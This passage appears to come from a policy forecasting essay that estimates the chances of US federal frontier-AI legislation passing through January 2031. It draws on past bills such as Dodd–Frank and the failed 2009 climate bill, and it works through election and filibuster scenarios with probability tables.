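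Vance is much less sympathetic. When AI executives asked for more oversight in September, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes his view to two worries: that heavy regulation would help China, and that large AI companies would use it to keep out smaller competitors. The FRONTIER Act does nothing about the first worry, but it partly answers the second because most of its duties fall only on companies with large revenues and AI budgets.

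DeSantis, who defends state AI laws, might oppose a federal ceiling that other Republicans see as the purpose of a deal. Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley, the Republicans most involved in writing frontier rules, are long shots, with 3.2% and 1.1% in the November betting average.

Campaign promises tell us more about which bills a president would sign than about which ones would get weeks of Senate time.

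### A climate bill with sixty Democrats

Barack Obama took office in 2009 with large majorities in Congress and a promise to limit greenhouse gas emissions. That June the House voted 219–212 to pass the American Clean Energy and Security Act, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits. Forty-four Democrats voted no, and the bill passed only because eight Republicans supported it.

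Democrats reached 60 Senate seats the next month, but the Senate never voted on the climate bill. Democrats from coal, oil and manufacturing states worried about energy prices, and health care took up most of the Senate's autumn. The Senate debated the health bill for nearly all of December and passed it on Christmas Eve with every Democratic vote. By the time senators returned to the climate bill, Democrats were down to 59 seats. Lindsey Graham, the main Republican in the negotiations, withdrew in April 2010, and Majority Leader Harry Reid gave up in July because he didn't have the votes.

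Democrats never had 60 votes for a climate bill, even when they held 60 Senate seats. Obama had used up the party's unity on health care, and members who had already cast one politically risky vote didn't want to cast another before the midterms.

The voting rights bill of January 2022 failed for nearly the opposite reason. All 50 Democratic senators supported it, but no Republican would vote to end debate, and Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema refused to change the rules. A president's bill can therefore have majority support in both chambers and still not pass.

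### Why Dodd–Frank passed

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 rewrote the rules for American banks after the financial crisis. It created new regulators and gave the government power to wind down failing firms. It was at least as intrusive as a testing mandate for AI would be, and a powerful industry fought much of it.

The House passed its version in December 2009 without any Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats had to bargain. By the decisive vote in July 2010 they held only 58 seats, because Robert Byrd had just died, and Russ Feingold of Wisconsin opposed the bill as too weak:

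58 − 1 + 3 Republicans = 60

One of the three, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, refused to vote yes until negotiators dropped a $19 billion levy on large financial firms. Obama signed the law on July 21, thirteen months after his Treasury Department published its proposal.

The difference from the climate bill was partly timing. Voters had just lived through the crisis, so a few Republicans saw more risk in defending banks than in regulating them. The costs also fell mainly on one industry, whereas a carbon cap would have raised energy prices in dozens of states.

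On that point, frontier AI looks more like banking than climate. A testing mandate would directly affect a handful of companies, most of them in California, and few senators would have to explain job losses at home. But most voters have not yet lived through an AI disaster, so the Republicans who might cross party lines, as Scott Brown did, have less reason to.

Dissent among Democrats could still defeat a bill. Kondik calculates that 18 Democratic senators will represent states Trump won, compared with 12 who, after the 2012 election, represented states Mitt Romney had won. These 18 may be more cautious about new federal powers, although several promised to regulate AI in the campaigns they just won. The dispute over state laws is probably the greater danger, because it divides even Democrats who want strict rules.

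Senate floor time is also limited. The Senate meets for roughly 35 weeks a year, and a contested bill can take two of them even if nobody offers serious amendments. Dodd–Frank took about three. In 2029 the Senate will also have to confirm a new president's cabinet, pass budget bills and decide whether to renew the temporary tax breaks on tips and overtime, which expire at the end of 2028. The 2025 rule change that lets the Senate confirm lower-level nominees in groups would free some time.

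Bills on frontier AI will also compete with other AI bills. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Stokel-Walker cites, 42% of registered voters said that limiting data center construction was very important or their most important issue. Congress could respond with a law on data centers, tell voters that it had acted on AI, and leave frontier models for later.

### Four possible governments

The chance that Democrats keep both chambers if they win the presidency is about 92%. Almost all of the risk is in the House. If Republicans win the presidency, they have perhaps an 11% chance of also taking both chambers, because of the Senate map. That gives:

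P(unified Democratic) = 0.65 × 0.92 ≈ 60%

P(unified Republican) = 0.35 × 0.11 ≈ 4%

The remaining 36% is the chance of divided government, usually under a Republican president. The next table combines these odds with the chance of a binding statute under each government, assuming none has passed by January 2029. The chances of a statute are judgments, like the inputs for 2027–28.

| Government in 2029–30 | Probability (range) | Any binding statute | Strength 2 or 3 | Strength 3 |
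|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Democratic | 60% (48–70%) | 54% | 35% | 26% |
| Unified Republican | 4% (1–8%) | 25% | 10% | 8% |
| Divided, Democratic president | 5% (2–10%) | 35% | 18% | 14% |
| Divided, Republican president | 31% (22–42%) | 27% | 13% | 11% |
| Weighted total | 100% | 44% | 26% | 20% |

For any binding statute, the total comes from:

0.60 × 54% + 0.04 × 25% + 0.05 × 35% + 0.31 × 27% ≈ 44%

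The 54% estimate for a law under a unified Democratic government is slightly above the historical rates. Edwards and colleagues' regression implies that 49% of important bills pass in a new president's first two years under unified government, and Curry and Lee found the same rate for majority parties' priorities. A Democratic president would probably want a law, and the Senate may have dropped the 60-vote rule by then. But failure to pass a law in 2027–28 would suggest that Democrats had not settled their argument over state laws, which Trump's departure wouldn't resolve.

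A unified Republican government would be more likely to try again to override state laws without replacing them. But it would need Democratic votes to get past a filibuster, and Democrats would ask for federal duties in return.

If a Democratic president faced a Republican House, House leaders could refuse to hold a vote, as they did in 2026. Under a Republican president, the odds are the same as for 2027–28. Trump's successor might be easier to persuade, particularly in a first year with little to lose, but failed negotiations in the previous two years would be a reason for pessimism.

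The total depends far more on what Democrats would do with power than on the election result. If the chance of unified Democratic control were 50% instead of 60%, with the difference going to divided government under a Republican president, the total would fall by three points, to 41%. If instead a unified Democratic government had a 35% chance of passing a law, the total would be 32%, and at 70% it would be 53%. A sensible working range for the total is 30% to 55%.

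### If the filibuster ends

The 54% for unified Democratic control is itself an average. It assumes a 60% chance that Democrats end the 60-vote rule for legislation, or weaken it enough to pass an AI bill, in time to matter. A binding statute then has a 60% chance of passing, compared with 45% if the rule survives:

0.60 × 60% + 0.40 × 45% = 54%

This table shows the totals across all four governments if one knew in advance what a unified Democratic Senate would do about the filibuster.

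| Filibuster under unified Democratic control | Any binding statute | Strength 2 or 3 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | 38% | 20% | 16% |
| Ends | 47% | 31% | 22% |

Ending the filibuster adds nine percentage points to the chance of any binding law, probably less than many advocates expect. A disclosure law could attract a few Republicans anyway, as Dodd–Frank did. If it couldn't, a split among Democrats might be the reason, and lowering the threshold from 60 votes to 51 helps only if at least 51 Democrats, or 50 and the vice president, agree on a text. Ending the filibuster raises the odds proportionally more for a law requiring independent testing with power to order corrections, for which Republican votes are hardest to find.

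A fight over the rules in early 2029 would also use up weeks of floor time and anger the moderate Republicans whose votes Democrats might still want.

### Before the 2030 midterm

The new government's best chance would come in 2029 and 2030, because every unified government that has faced a midterm since 1990 has lost at least one chamber. The 2030 Senate map will also be less favorable to Democrats, whose caucus holds 19 of the 33 seats up that year, including those of its two independents.

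Two years is a short time to write a complicated law from scratch. Obama signed the health care law in his 15th month and Dodd–Frank in his 19th, and both drew on proposals that committees and officials had prepared earlier. Sponsors who wanted to pass an AI law by the summer of 2030 would need an agreed draft in early 2029. Getting a bill through committee in 2027 could therefore be worth the effort even if Trump vetoes it, since the next Congress could introduce nearly the same text and skip much of the debate.

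Democrats may also turn down a modest bargain with Trump if they expect to win unified control in 2029 and pass a stronger law without him. On these estimates, waiting would be a poor choice for anyone who mainly wants some binding law. Democrats have a 60% chance of unified control and, if they get it, a 54% chance of passing a binding statute, so waiting succeeds about one time in three (0.60 × 54% ≈ 32%). Someone who thinks a weak federal law with a ceiling on state rules is worse than nothing could reasonably prefer to wait.

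### The odds through January 2031

The 44% applies only if no law passes in 2027–28, so the two periods combine like this:

0.27 + (1 − 0.27) × 0.44 ≈ 0.59

The 1% chance that the current Congress passes a law doesn't change the rounded figure. The working ranges for the two periods, 15% to 40% and 30% to 55%, give a cumulative chance of between about 40% and 73%.

Stronger laws need an extra step, because a weak law passed in 2027–28 would change what Congress does next. It could give regulators the evidence to ask for more power. It could also let members say that the problem was solved, and if the law included a ceiling, states could no longer press Congress by passing stricter rules on the same subjects. The second effect seems likelier to win out in the short run. Suppose Congress has a 15% chance of moving up to strength 2 or 3 in 2029–30 after passing a strength 1 law, compared with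 26% if it has passed nothing. The cumulative chance of a law at strength 2 or 3 is then:

0.13 + 0.73 × 0.26 + 0.14 × 0.15 ≈ 34%

Here 0.14 is the chance that Congress passes only a strength 1 law in 2027–28. The same method gives about 27% for a law that lets officials block or halt a model, assuming a 10% chance that Congress adds that power to a weaker law already in force.
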